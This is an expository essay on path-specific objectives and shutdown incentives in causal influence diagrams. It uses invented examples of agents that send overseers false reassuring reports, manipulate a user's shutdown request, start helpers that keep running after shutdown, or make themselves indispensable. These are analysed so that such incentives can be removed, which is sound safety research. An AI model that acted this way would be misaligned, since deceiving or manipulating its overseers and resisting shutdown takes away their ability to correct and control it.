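# Path-specific objectives that let an agent inform overseers without manipulating them

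## Causal diagrams and the incentive to influence an overseer

Path-specific objectives score an artificial agent so that it gains nothing by influencing a chosen part of the world, such as its overseer's beliefs. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) gave the idea its general form in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, using causal influence diagrams, which are graphs that show what affects what and mark where an agent acts and what it is scored on. One use for the idea is oversight. An overseer can let an AI agent continue a task or shut it down, but often knows little about the task beyond what the agent reports. An agent that scores better by continuing therefore has a reason to slant its reports. It is hard to remove that reason without also removing the agent's reason to answer questions.

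In this invented example, an agent is moving a company's customer records from an old database to a new one. Partway through, a fault appears and some records arrive damaged. The overseer can tell that something has gone wrong but not how bad it is, and asks for a report before deciding whether the agent should continue or shut down (decision H). The agent gets 10 points if it continues and 1 point for an accurate report. It has three options.

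| What the agent sends | Chance that the overseer continues | Expected points from continuing | Points for accuracy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plain, accurate report | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A false, reassuring report | 0.9 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Nothing | 0.5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

An agent that maximises its expected score sends the false report, even if its designers did not want it to. They rewarded finished migrations and added a reward for honesty that was too small to change the agent's choice. A reward of more than 8 points for accuracy would make the agent report honestly, but only if the other numbers stay the same. If continuing were worth 100 points, the reward for honesty would have to exceed 80.

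### The example as a diagram

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) sorts the nodes of such a graph by role. A decision node is something the agent chooses. A utility node is something the agent is scored on, and the agent tries to maximize the sum of its utility nodes. Everything else is a chance node. An arrow means that one thing directly affects another, and an arrow into a decision node, called an information link, means that the agent knows the first thing when it chooses. The arrows never form a loop.

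A diagram of the migration needs five nodes. The extent of the damage and H are chance nodes, the report is the agent's decision, and there are two utility nodes, one for the accuracy point and one for the points from continuing. An information link runs from the damage to the report, since the agent can see the damage. Arrows run from the damage and the report to the accuracy point, because accuracy depends on both. The remaining arrows run from the report to H and from H to the points from continuing. No arrow runs from the damage to H, because the overseer learns how bad the damage is only through the report.

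The overseer's decision is a chance node because the diagram describes the agent's problem, in which the overseer is part of the environment. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, treat the human's request the same way in their general model of shutdown, which has a longer chain. The agent acts, the human makes a request, the agent chooses whether to obey, the system and any helpers it has created do or do not shut down, and a utility follows. That utility is the human's, whereas the points in the migration example are the agent's. The migration example also leaves out the agent's choice about whether to obey and assumes that it stops when told to.

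The diagram gives only the structure. To calculate anything, we also need a structural function for each node except the decision. This function computes the node's value from its parents (the nodes with arrows into it) and its own random input. The decision gets its function when the agent adopts a policy, a rule that maps what the agent knows to what it does. The diagram is then an ordinary causal model, and we can compute each node's value after those of its parents.

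Let the random input for H be the overseer's wariness that day, a whole number from 1 to 10, each equally likely. The overseer continues only at wariness 1 after a plain report, at 5 or below after silence, and at 9 or below after a reassuring report. This function reproduces the probabilities in the table.

### Interventions and nested counterfactuals

An intervention, written do(X=x), replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves every other function unchanged. Under do(H=continue), somebody overrides the overseer and the migration goes on. This does not change the agent's report, which comes before H. But an outsider who merely saw the overseer continue, and did not know the agent's policy, would have some evidence that the report had been reassuring.

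Interventions also give a meaning to "what H would have been". H_d is the value H takes under do(D=d), where D is the report and d is one of the three options. Suppose the agent sent the false report and the overseer continued. The overseer's wariness must then have been between 1 and 9. Only an overseer at wariness 1 would also have continued after a plain report, so the chance that this one would have is one in nine. If the function is changed so that a plain report satisfies only an overseer at wariness 10, who trusts candid reports and distrusts comforting ones, every probability in the table stays the same but that chance drops to zero. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, uses the example of a lawn and a sprinkler to show that two models can give the same result for every intervention and still differ on what would have happened in a particular case.

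A nested counterfactual takes the value a variable would have had in one scenario and uses it to calculate an outcome in another. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, give the example of a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online, which affects test results both directly and through attendance. To count only the effect through attendance, one can ask what the results would be if the lecture stayed offline but attendance fell to what it would have been with the lecture online.

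In the migration, the corresponding quantity is U_{H_d}, the agent's total score if H were as it would have been under another report d. To compute it:

1. Fix all the random inputs, including the overseer's wariness.
2. Run the model with the other report d and write down the value of H.
3. Run it again with the agent's actual report, but force H to the value from step 2, and read off the score.
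4. Average over the random inputs.

Take the false report as the actual one and the plain report as d. The agent still lies, so it earns nothing for accuracy, but the overseer reacts as they would have to the truth and continues with probability 0.1. The expected score is 1. Turn it round, with a plain report and the overseer's reaction to the false one, and the score is 10. (Both versions of the wariness function give these averages, because the points simply add up.)

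### The instrumental control incentive

The comparison needed is now at hand: the score the agent expects, against the score it would expect if H did not respond to its actual choice. *Agent Incentives* (2021) uses it to define an instrumental control incentive. With one decision to make, there is such an incentive on a variable X if, for every optimal policy π*, there is some alternative decision d such that

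E_{π*}[U_{X_d} | pa] ≠ E_{π*}[U | pa]

Here E is the expected value when the agent follows π*, U is its total utility, and pa is what the agent knows when it decides. In the migration, once the agent sees the damage, the only optimal policy is to give the false report, and the right-hand side is 9. With d as the plain report, the left-hand side is 1. So there is an instrumental control incentive on H, worth 8 points.

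The sign is "not equal", so it covers pressure in both directions. If the designers had awarded 20 points for being shut down, the agent would gain by alarming the overseer. This is a realistic mistake. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) proves, for a simple three-step model, that the agent will give up some reward to stop its programmers from pressing the shutdown button if the reward for shutdown is too low, and to get them to press it if that reward is too high. The paper notes that in the second case the agent might do harm on purpose to get the button pressed.

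Earlier work used a looser concept, the value of control, which a variable has if the agent would do better by being able to set it at will. Carey and colleagues found this too broad. A chess program would do better if it could make its opponent resign at once, but it has no means of doing so, and the potential benefit explains nothing about how it plays. The newer definition counts only influence that the agent can exert through its own decision.

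That restriction gives the graphical criterion that an instrumental control incentive on X is possible only if a directed path (one that follows the arrows) runs from the decision through X to a utility node.

In Carey's proof, if there is no such path, then either the decision cannot change X or X cannot change the utility. Resetting X to what it would have been under another decision therefore doesn't affect the utility, and the two sides of the formula are equal. If there is such a path, one can always choose functions that produce an incentive. For example, the decision can be 0 or 1, each later variable on the path, including the utility, can copy the one before it, and everything else can be 0. The best decision is then 1, which gives a utility of 1. Resetting X to its value under decision 0 changes the utility to 0, so the two sides differ.

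The path through H is report → H → points from continuing. If we add a node between the report and H for what the overseer believes about the damage, that node is also on the path. In this sense, an agent rewarded according to the overseer's decision is rewarded according to the overseer's beliefs.

Other variables fail the test. No path runs from the report to the extent of the damage, so the agent has no incentive to influence it, even though the agent would score higher if the records were undamaged (its reassuring report would then be true, and worth 10 points). If each report also goes into a maintenance log that has no bearing on the score, the agent affects the log every time but gains nothing by it, so the log entry is only a side effect.

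### What the criterion leaves open

The criterion can rule out an incentive but cannot show that one is present. The same five nodes and arrows also fit an overseer who has privately decided to toss a coin whatever the report contains, in which case there is no incentive on H. When Carey wrote, nobody had established how often an incentive is present when the graph allows one.

The graph also doesn't show how strong an incentive is. If the chance of continuing is 0.49 after a plain report and 0.51 after a false one, the agent still has an incentive to influence H. But the higher chance of continuing adds only a fifth of a point, so the one point for accuracy is enough to make the agent honest.

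Even in a fully specified model, an agent can have an incentive to control H without planning to mislead the overseer. If the reward for accuracy rises to 9 points, the plain report scores 10 and the false one 9, so the best policy is to tell the truth. But the agent would score 18 if the overseer reacted to that truthful report as they would to the false one, so the inequality holds and the incentive remains. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes intention, which concerns why the agent chose its policy, from an instrumental control incentive, which concerns whether optimal policies would gain or lose from control over the variable. Roughly, an agent intends its effect on H if some worse policy would have done at least as well, had that effect been guaranteed. By that test, the agent in the original example intends to influence H, but the truthful agent with the higher accuracy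 reward does not. Intention and instrumental control incentives still share a graphical criterion, so cutting the path rules out both.

This analysis depends on a causal diagram that somebody has drawn. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls this kind of analysis descriptive for that reason, and adds that an incentive that never enters the agent's decision problem will not change what the agent does. But agents can also use such diagrams themselves. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025), language-model agents draft a diagram of their own task, act on it and revise it as they go.

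### Two demands that pull apart

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its programmers try to correct it, and they list four conditions. The agent must tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not attempt to manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. And it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it and any new agents it builds.

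In the migration, the duty to assist conflicts with the ban on manipulation. To assist, the agent has to tell the overseer about the damaged records, which lowers the chance of continuing to 0.1, from the 0.5 it would be if the agent stayed silent. The false report raises it to 0.9. Both reports influence H along the same arrow and by the same amount, so a rule against influencing H would forbid both, and the agent could comply by staying silent. The direction of the influence doesn't distinguish honest reporting from manipulation either. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that lowers the chance of shutdown without manipulating anyone, because it takes extra care to ensure that a new subagent will accept correction and thereby helps convince its programmers that it is safe.

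One could penalise the bad messages. With an 8-point penalty, a false report is worth 1 point, but silence is still worth 5 and the truth 2, so the agent says nothing. If silence also carries a 5-point penalty, the agent has a reason to look for a message in which every sentence is true but which never mentions the damaged records. Such a message earns 9 points if it keeps the chance of continuing at 0.8 and passes as accurate. Soares and colleagues expected this, arguing that a penalty gives the agent a reason to search for ways of changing its programmers' beliefs that the definition of deception misses. They consider a system that runs such a search badly designed even if the search fails, and they wanted agents that never have the incentive. But an agent with nothing to gain through H also has no incentive through H to help the overseer decide well.

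There are four views on how an agent can inform an overseer without manipulating them. Farquhar and colleagues would use a path-specific objective that leaves out the agent's influence on the overseer's decision. Carey and Everitt would instead require the agent to ensure that the overseer is vigilant, meaning that the overseer asks for shutdown whenever continuing looks worse given the information they have. A third view is that information and manipulation reach the overseer by the same path, so no choice of paths can allow one and block the other. The fourth is that the messages themselves should be judged, through rules about what an agent may tell an overseer and approval given in advance.

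## The case for removing the overseer's decision from the agent's objective

Farquhar and colleagues think the usual remedy for a bad incentive, writing a better reward, fails where the reward would have to cover a person's beliefs, preferences or decisions, because nobody can write down which ones are desirable. In the migration, the designers would have to score the overseer's decision, but they have an overseer because they don't know in advance when the agent should stop. Even a good scoring rule would give the agent a reason to push the overseer towards whichever decision scored highest, using any message that worked.

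Farquhar and colleagues would rather the agent had nothing to gain from the overseer's decision. An agent that answers questions changes the overseer's beliefs with every answer. They ask only that no such change count in the agent's favour, not that the agent avoid changing those beliefs or keep them constant. They compare this to asking a judge to apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences. The ruling will still have those consequences, but the judge should not choose it for their sake.

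### Taylor's formula for ignoring a channel

Farquhar and colleagues generalise a formula that Jessica Taylor wrote down in 2016, from an idea of Chris Olah's. An agent's action A affects an outcome C partly through some channel B, and the agent should maximise the utility U(C) while ignoring the effect through B. B could be the source code of the program that computes the agent's reward, which the agent might otherwise rewrite. Let d and d′ be probability distributions over actions. Then

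v_d(d′) = E[U(C)], where A ~ d, A′ ~ d′, B ~ P(B | do(A)) and C ~ P(C | do(A′), do(B))

In this calculation, an action A drawn from d determines the channel, and a second action A′ drawn from d′ determines everything else. A distribution d is optimal if no d′ gives a higher v_d(d′), meaning that the agent could not do better by changing its action if the channel kept responding to the old one.

In the migration, B is the overseer's decision H. Whatever d is, the chance of continuing is the same for every choice of A′, so the plain report always scores one point higher, for accuracy. The only distribution that passes the test is therefore the one that assigns probability 1 to the plain report.

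Sometimes only a random choice passes, and Taylor used a fixed-point theorem to show that some distribution always does. Suppose an agent picks 0 or 1, an opponent sees the pick and copies it, and the agent scores a point if the two differ. "Always 0" fails because the formula holds the opponent's pick at 0, which makes switching to 1 look better. "Always 1" fails for the same reason. A fair coin passes with a value of 0.5, although the agent's actual score is always zero. Later versions of the idea have the same gap between calculated and actual scores. The gap is deliberate, because an agent that ignores a channel has to misjudge how well it will do.

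*A brief note on factoring out certain variables* proposes a simpler rule, which cuts the arrow from A to B by using a separate default distribution for the channel. Taylor replied that the default may be nothing like the agent's real behaviour. If the default is to act at random, and humans never press the shutdown button on an agent that acts at random, the agent is sure that nobody will press it and doesn't check. Farquhar and colleagues still use a default, and choosing it is a separate problem.

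### Delicate and robust state

Their paper divides the world into a delicate state, Z, and a robust state, S. The delicate state is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. The robust state is everything else, which designers are content for the agent to optimise. For example, a recommender system's designers might know exactly how to price the bandwidth it uses but have no idea how to value a change in its users' politics.

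Farquhar and colleagues give five reasons why a reward for Z may be impossible or undesirable. Z's values may have no ethical ranking, as with political views, or the designers may not trust themselves to describe the ranking. The agent may be able to disable the reward, as when Z is the program that computes it. The law may forbid the reward, since an agent that deliberately moves a market price may be manipulating the market. Or the designers may want to keep roles separate, as with the judge. This last reason best fits an overseer's decision, which is a useful check only while the agent isn't trying to influence it.

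Leaving Z out of the reward function does not solve the problem, because an agent can still gain reward through Z's effect on S. At each step, the next S and the next Z can both depend on the current S, the current Z and the action. The agent in the migration gained from the overseer's beliefs this way, even though nobody had rewarded it for them.

Farquhar and colleagues add that removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if the delicate state is stable, meaning that influence not aimed at the state is unlikely to harm it.

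### From Pearl's path-specific effect to an objective

To drop one route of influence from a score, we need a definition of the effect that is left. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gave one, with the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, and aspirin also affects the disease. The manufacturer is thinking of removing the side effect and wants to know whether the drug would still work. Fixing everyone's aspirin at one dose would not answer this, because patients differ and some of them have headaches for other reasons. Pearl instead holds each patient's aspirin at whatever that patient would have taken without the drug:

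E(Y_{x, Z_{x*}}) − E(Y_{x*})

Here Y is recovery, x is treatment, x* is no treatment, and Z is the amount of aspirin. In the first term, patients receive the treatment but take as much aspirin as they would without it, and in the second they receive no treatment. Likewise, an overseer may order a shutdown for reasons unrelated to anything the agent reported, and those reasons should remain in the calculation.

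For larger graphs, Pearl lets us choose which arrows to keep. Each variable then receives the new value of a parent along a kept arrow, and along any other arrow the value which that parent would have had under x*. Suppose x affects z and w, z affects w and y, and w affects y. To measure only the effect along x → z → w → y, we compute

y = f_Y(z*, f_W(f_Z(x), x*))

Here z* is the value of z under x*, each f is the function for the variable in its subscript, and the formula omits the random inputs. The function for w gets the new z, while the function for y gets the old one. An intervention that fixes z at a single value could not do this, because z has to take two values at once.

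The path-specific objective applies this to an agent's choice. It takes a set of arrows to keep, G′, a default action ā, and a policy π that we assume the agent will follow at later steps. The score for an action a is the effect on total utility of taking a instead of ā, carried only along G′:

U^{G′,ā}_{π,a}(ε) = SE_{G′}(a, ā; U, ε), computed in the model M_{π,ā}

SE is Pearl's path-specific effect, ε stands for all the random inputs, and M_{π,ā} is the model with π and ā filled in. Filling in the later decisions leaves only one decision to make, so the definition of an instrumental control incentive applies.

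Proposition 1 of the paper gives us a way to calculate this. Farquhar and colleagues remove every arrow to the next delicate state from the present action or a later one. They also remove the arrows from the robust state to the next delicate state, because an agent could otherwise influence the overseer indirectly, for example by altering a status page that the overseer reads. No directed path then runs from the action to the delicate state Z, so by the graphical criterion the reduced graph allows no instrumental control incentive on Z.

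The next step is to work out what the agent maximises. In Pearl's modified model, every function that takes Z as an input receives Z_ā, the value that Z would have had under the default action. The path-specific effect is the return from a in that model minus the return from ā. The second term is the same whichever a the agent considers, so it cannot change the choice, and we can drop it. That leaves

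U_{π, Z_ā, a}(ε)

This is the ordinary return from taking a and then following π, except that the delicate state develops as it would have after ā.

The objective is the same nested counterfactual that served as a test for control incentives. An agent that is optimal for this objective is optimal for the reduced graph, so we have to read its incentives from that graph. In the real world, the agent's actions still affect Z, but those effects no longer enter its score. This holds only if the value filled in for Z does not depend on anything the action affects.

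### The migration with the path removed

Let H be the delicate state, and let silence be the default action. The overseer continues with probability 0.5 after silence, so every option now gets 5 points from continuing.

| What the agent sends | Original total | Points from continuing, with H as under silence | Points for accuracy | Path-specific total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plain, accurate report | 2 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
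| A false, reassuring report | 9 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Nothing | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The agent sends the plain report. Under the ordinary objective, the reward for accuracy had to exceed 8 points to get this result. Now any positive reward is enough, whatever continuing is worth, so the designers no longer need to guess how much the agent could gain by lying.

The overseer actually receives the plain report and continues with probability 0.1. The agent's true expected total is 2, although its objective gives it 6, and this low true total is intended.

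Without the point for accuracy, all three options score 5, so the agent no longer has a motive to mislead or to inform. If the computing time needed to write a report lowered its score by even a hundredth of a point, it would not write one. The designers therefore have to separately reward the permitted path, from the report to accuracy, and the score for accuracy must not depend on what the overseer believes. If the overseer graded the report on how convincing it was, the agent could again raise its score by influencing the overseer's beliefs. The designers could avoid this by having the report compared with the records.

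The objective also rewards only what the accuracy score measures. A message that contains only true sentences but omits the damaged records would now score 5 + 1 = 6, the same as the plain report, if it passed as accurate. The agent has no incentive to search for such a message, as Soares and colleagues wanted, but it also has none to avoid one, so the designers would need to reward completeness as well.

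A designer could also remove less from the objective. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats path-specific objectives as the ready-made way to remove an agent's incentive to control a human veto. It distinguishes the agent's conduct from any direct effect the agent has on how the human observes that conduct. Removing only the direct effect would still let the agent benefit when the overseer sees good work and allows it to continue. Farquhar and colleagues remove that benefit too.

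### The barging experiment

Farquhar and colleagues tested the objective in a very small environment where an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is standing on the short path, next to a river. The person's position is the delicate state, and the agent has three actions.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | 1 point, episode ends | 1 point, episode ends |
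| Take the short way | Nothing happens | 10 points, episode ends |
| Barge | Person falls in the river, 0 points | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent barges the person into the river, takes the short way and scores 10. The researchers also computed an "oracle" score, which subtracts 11 points for barging to represent what the designers really care about. The ordinary agent's oracle score is −1.

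The path-specific agent evaluates each plan as if the person will stay where they are now. On that assumption, barging does not clear a path and the short way earns nothing, so the agent takes the long way for 1 point. Its oracle score is also 1.

In a second, "ε-greedy" variant, the agent takes a random action at each step with probability 0.1, so it sometimes barges the person into the river by accident. At the next step the person is already in the river, so the position held fixed is now "river", and the agent takes the short path. This variant averages 1.43 points, with an oracle score of 0.9. An agent that never used the short path would have a lower oracle score, because it would still be penalized for the accidents but wouldn't gain from the shorter route.

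So the agent responds to the delicate state as it finds it but does not change it for profit. In the migration, it would carry on if the overseer chose to continue and would stop if they didn't, without trying to bring about either. The experiment illustrates the mathematics more than it tests the method on a hard case. Here the designers could simply have penalised barging, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, and their argument concerns cases where nobody can write the penalty. The agent's willingness to profit from its own accident is also less comfortable than the scores suggest. They say that this is what we want "in many cases", and an overseer who has misread an honest report is arguably not one of them. (In their other experiment, a simulated recommender system, users' preferences drifted even without an incentive to shift them.)

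### Earlier proposals of the same form

Several earlier safety proposals are path-specific objectives with different choices of delicate state and default. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) considers an agent that can alter its own reward function. In its example, an agent should learn from its user whether to collect rocks or diamonds, but can score more by changing the reward function and preventing a correction. Under current-reward-function optimisation, the agent evaluates future states with its present reward function, so it gains nothing by editing that function. The reward function is the delicate state, and its present value is the default.

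A frozen preference model does the same for a recommender system. *Agent Incentives* describes a system that benefits from making its users' opinions more predictable, and a redesign that rewards it for the clicks predicted from a model of their original opinions. *Discovering Agents* (2022) notes that if designers train this model on past clicks, as is common, a change in how people react to recommended content would also change the predicted clicks. The score would still depend on opinions that the recommendations had already influenced. The redesign removes the incentive only if the designers derive the predictions in some other way, such as by the procedure Farquhar and colleagues describe.

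In uninfluenceable reward learning, an agent learns its goal from evidence that its own actions cannot sway. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) gives the example of a robot at a concert that hands out wristbands to people old enough to drink, then serves at the bar. The robot loses a point each time it asks for identification, and a point if a human check, made 1% of the time, finds that it got a wristband wrong. It gains a point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband and loses one for each drink it serves to someone without. Its best policy is to give everybody a wristband, because the expected penalty for a wrong wristband is smaller than the reward from a sale.

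Their remedy is to reward drinks according to whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had always asked for identification. Nothing the robot does at the door can change this, so it now gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are old enough. Always asking would itself be a poor policy, with an expected score of −1, but it makes a good default. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that this method doesn't suit events that humans want to use to control the agent. For example, an overseer's request to shut down has to work in the real world, whatever would have happened in the counterfactual one.

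### Two versions for shutdown

Utility indifference, an earlier method, compensates the agent for being stopped. Let R^N be the normal reward and R^S the reward that applies after a shutdown request. In the shutdown model of Carey and Everitt, the agent chooses an early policy π₁ before the request and a later policy after it. The compensation is

f(π₁) = E[R^N | H = continue] − E[R^S | H = shutdown]

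and the agent maximises the expected value of R^N if the overseer continues, and of R^S + f(π₁) if the overseer asks for shutdown. When we substitute for f, the chance of a request cancels out, and the total is E[R^N | H = continue]. (The formula as Carey and Everitt print it has R^N in place of R^S beside the compensation, but the two cases balance only with R^S.)

This compensation removes the agent's motive to influence the shutdown request, but the agent now plans as if no request could come. Suppose finishing a migration is worth 10 points, and the agent can start a helper program that adds 2 points but keeps running after a shutdown request. The designers set the shutdown reward R^S to −50 if anything is still running and to 0 otherwise. With the helper, the compensation is 12 − (−50) = 62, so the agent gets 12 whether it is asked to shut down or continues. Without the helper, it would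 get 10. The agent therefore starts the helper, because the compensation cancels the penalty.

Causal indifference, which Carey and Everitt credit to Taylor, uses interventions instead:

maximise E[R^N | do(H = continue)] + E[R^S | do(H = shutdown)]

The agent must do well in both cases and cannot change their weights. With the helper, the agent scores 12 − 50 = −38, and without it 10 + 0 = 10, so it either does without the helper or builds one that stops on request. In general, the agent prepares for shutdown without trying to cause or prevent it. Carey and Everitt class this as a path-specific objective that removes the path from the early decision to H. The objective also matches the figures for the migration. If the accuracy point counts in both rewards, the plain report scores (10 + 1) + (0 + 1) = 12 and the false one 10. These scores are double the 6 and 5 in the table above because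 silence also happened to give the two decisions equal weight.

Conditioning on the overseer's decision, unlike intervening on it, also gives the agent a reason to tie that decision to other events. A comment on *A brief note on factoring out certain variables* describes an agent that enters a lottery and arranges for the shutdown button to be pressed if it loses. Given that nobody pressed the button, the agent must have won, so an agent that maximises E[R^N | H = continue] would find the lottery attractive however poor the odds. Under do(H = continue), the strategy fails because the unpressed button is no evidence about the lottery.

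But interventions have their own problems, as Taylor showed in *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*. She imagined a hidden mechanism that, on rare occasions, jams the button or presses it by itself. If the agent scores only on those occasions, it gains nothing by pushing or guarding the button, which has the same effect as the formula. However, the agent then treats the button as unrelated to what the humans intend, and will accept bad bets as a result. It also plans for a world in which people pressed the button, found that it didn't work, and turned to other means, such as bombs. This gives it a reason to manipulate them psychologically so that they don't try, which would protect its normal reward in that world.

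The same thing could happen in the migration. With H held at "continue", an overseer who has read an alarming report might still cut the power to the database, so the agent would again gain by reassuring them. Cutting the path at the overseer's beliefs instead of at H would close this route, provided the diagram includes it. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) makes the general point that the lack of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if the agent still has an incentive on a proxy for it.

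Neither form of indifference gives the agent a reason to tell the overseer what they need to know, and Carey and Everitt give a case where both fail. A human prefers shutdown half the time, and an agent can manipulate them so that they may not ask for it. Manipulation also benefits the agent in a way that doesn't depend on the request, so holding the request fixed doesn't deter it. Both kinds of agent manipulate the human and then obey whatever request results. The human's expected utility is −1/4, below the zero that Carey and Everitt count as acceptable. Their proofs that indifference leads to safe shutdown therefore have to assume that an indifferent agent will leave the overseer vigilant.

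## The case for requiring that the overseer understands the situation

Indifference gives an agent no reason to inform its overseer, so Carey and Everitt define safety by the outcome. The overseer should end up giving the right instruction, and the agent should carry it out. The agent may influence the overseer along the way, and in the migration it has to, because the overseer relies on its report.

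### Obedience, vigilance and caution

The definitions use the chain of events in their shutdown model, written

D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U

possibly with other variables in between. D₁ and D₂ are the agent's decisions before and after the human's request H, which is 0 for "shut down" and 1 for "continue". S is 0 if the agent and all its helpers have shut down. Zero is a neutral level of the human's utility U, and a policy π is beneficial if E^π[U] ≥ 0. D₂ and S are separate because an agent may try to stop and fail, for example if a helper that it started earlier keeps running. The model covers a single request, which can stand for one moment in a longer task.

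An agent is obedient if

P^π(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1

The intervention makes this a demanding test, because an agent can fail without ever disobeying an actual request. An agent that has made sure nobody will ever ask it to stop still fails if it would have ignored such a request.

The human is vigilant if

E^π[U | pa^H] < E^π[U_{S=0} | pa^H] implies H = 0

Here pa^H is what the human knows when making the request, and U_{S=0} is the utility they would get if the system shut down. A vigilant human requests shutdown whenever, given what they know, the expected utility of letting the agent continue is lower than that of stopping it. Both expectations depend on the agent's actual policy, not on what the human believes about it. A vigilant human may also request shutdown unnecessarily, so someone who always requests it is vigilant however little they know. Better information lets a human be vigilant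 with fewer requests. An agent ensures vigilance if the human is vigilant with probability 1.

Finally, an agent is cautious if

E^π[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0

Without this condition, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. In the migration, it might erase the old database before the new one works. Stopping the agent would then leave the company with no usable customer records, so even a vigilant overseer would let it continue.

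Carey and Everitt call a policy that meets all three conditions "shutdown instructable". *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes shutdown instructability as stronger and more nuanced than its own definition. That definition allows an agent to resist shutdown for a while, even by improperly influencing the decision, as long as it shuts down later.

### A chatbot that works out what its user wants

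The paper's main example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. The user's preference L is 1 if they value the conversation and 0 if they don't, with equal probability. The chatbot first chooses whether to manipulate the user (M = 1) or not (M = 0). The user then makes the request

H = M ⊕ L

where ⊕, "exclusive or", gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match. The request therefore equals the user's preference if the chatbot leaves them alone, and is the opposite if it manipulates them. The chatbot then decides whether to go on (S = 1) or stop (S = 0), and the user's utility is

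U = S(2L − 1)

This is 1 if the chatbot keeps talking to someone who values it, −1 if it keeps talking to someone who doesn't, and 0 if it stops.

| Policy | User who values the conversation | User who doesn't | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect and obey | Asks to continue, chatbot continues: 1 | Asks to stop, chatbot stops: 0 | 1/2 |
| Manipulate and obey | Asks to stop, chatbot stops: 0 | Asks to continue, chatbot continues: −1 | −1/2 |
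| Manipulate and invert | Asks to stop, chatbot continues: 1 | Asks to continue, chatbot stops: 0 | 1/2 |

Manipulating and obeying fails vigilance, because a user who would be better off stopping asks to continue. Manipulating and inverting benefits the user as much as respecting and obeying, since the chatbot knows how it has distorted the request and can infer the user's real preference from it. This policy fails obedience because the chatbot always continues under do(H = 0). But it passes vigilance, because the chatbot always stops when continuing would hurt the user, so the user never needs to ask. Vigilance therefore rules out this kind of manipulation only when combined with obedience.

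Carey and Everitt call a policy shutdown aligned if it shuts down whenever it should, whether or not the human asks. A policy that manipulates the human and then does the opposite of what the human asks can therefore qualify. Shutdown alignment has the practical advantage that nobody has to watch the agent all the time. Together with caution, it also guarantees that the policy is beneficial, so preferring instructability requires a reason other than the average result.

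### The guarantee, and who is in control

To prove that a shutdown instructable policy is beneficial, let A be the set of situations, described by what the human knows, in which continuing would be worse than stopping.

1. In any situation in A, a vigilant human asks for shutdown and an obedient agent shuts down, so the human gets the utility of stopping.
2. In any other situation, going on is at least as good as stopping, because otherwise it would belong to A.
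3. The human therefore never expects less than stopping would give them. What they know comes before the agent's response, so forcing a shutdown does not change how likely each situation is, and we can average over them to get E^π[U] ≥ E^π[U_{S=0}].
4. By caution, the right-hand side is at least zero.

This is a modest guarantee: on average the human does no worse than the neutral level.

The chatbot's two beneficial policies differ in how well they serve the human if the human changes what they want and acts on it. Carey and Everitt discuss non-obstruction, which requires that the human would still be at least as well off after such a change as under shutdown. Formally, E^π[U] ≥ E^π[U_{S=0}] must still hold after replacing the function for U, the function for H, or both. They consider a user who comes to care only about being obeyed. Say this user loses a point whenever the chatbot ignores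 a request to stop, and otherwise gets zero. The chatbot that manipulates and inverts ignores such a request half the time, so the user's expected utility is −1/2, while shutting down would give 0. With the chatbot that respects and obeys, the user never loses a point.

Their theorem is that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change that preserves vigilance, meaning the human is still vigilant wherever they were before. If the policy is obedient and ensures vigilance, steps 1 to 3 of the proof still apply after such a change. A new utility function does not affect whether the agent shuts down, because U comes after S, and a new way of making requests does not affect obedience, because do(H = 0) overrides it. Conversely, if the agent would disobey or the human would fail to be vigilant in even one possible situation, some utility function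 penalizes that situation enough to make the policy worse than shutdown.

The argument for such strict conditions is that if any of them fails, the human is worse off under some set of values. But the theorem doesn't cover people who become less attentive when their preferences change. It also doesn't require caution, so an indispensable agent can count as non-obstructive.

In another of their examples, the agent is wrong about how manipulation affects the operator. The operator wants one of three actions, and manipulation may shift the operator's report to the next action on the list. The agent uses cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a method in which it learns the operator's preferences from their behaviour while trying to satisfy them. If it thinks the shift is likely, it manipulates the operator, corrects for the shift, and expects a utility above 2/3. But if the operator reports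 accurately despite the manipulation, the correction makes the agent choose wrongly every time, and it gets −2/3. An agent that doesn't manipulate and does as the operator says gets 2/3 whether or not manipulation would have shifted the report.

### What indifference has to assume

Causal indifference could also produce a shutdown instructable agent, but only under additional assumptions. In Carey and Everitt's theorem, the shutdown reward is −k if anything is still running after a request and 0 otherwise. With k large enough, the penalty for disobeying exceeds anything the agent could gain elsewhere, so it obeys as long as some obedient policy exists. But the theorem assumes that, for every sufficiently large k, the indifferent agent's best policy ensures vigilance and caution. Carey and Everitt call the step from indifference to vigilance a bridging assumption. Utility indifference requires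 it too, and also requires the agent to be able to obey regardless of what it did before the request.

The assumption is reasonable when the overseer can see what is happening and the agent would have to take extra steps to confuse them. This is probably true of someone watching a robot mop a floor. The assumption fails if the agent gains from manipulation for a reason unrelated to the request, as in the case where both kinds of indifferent agent leave the human with −1/4.

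It can also fail without manipulation, if the overseer needs information that only the agent has and the designers have not rewarded accuracy. In the migration, an overseer who hears nothing continues half the time, even if stopping is usually better for faults like this one.

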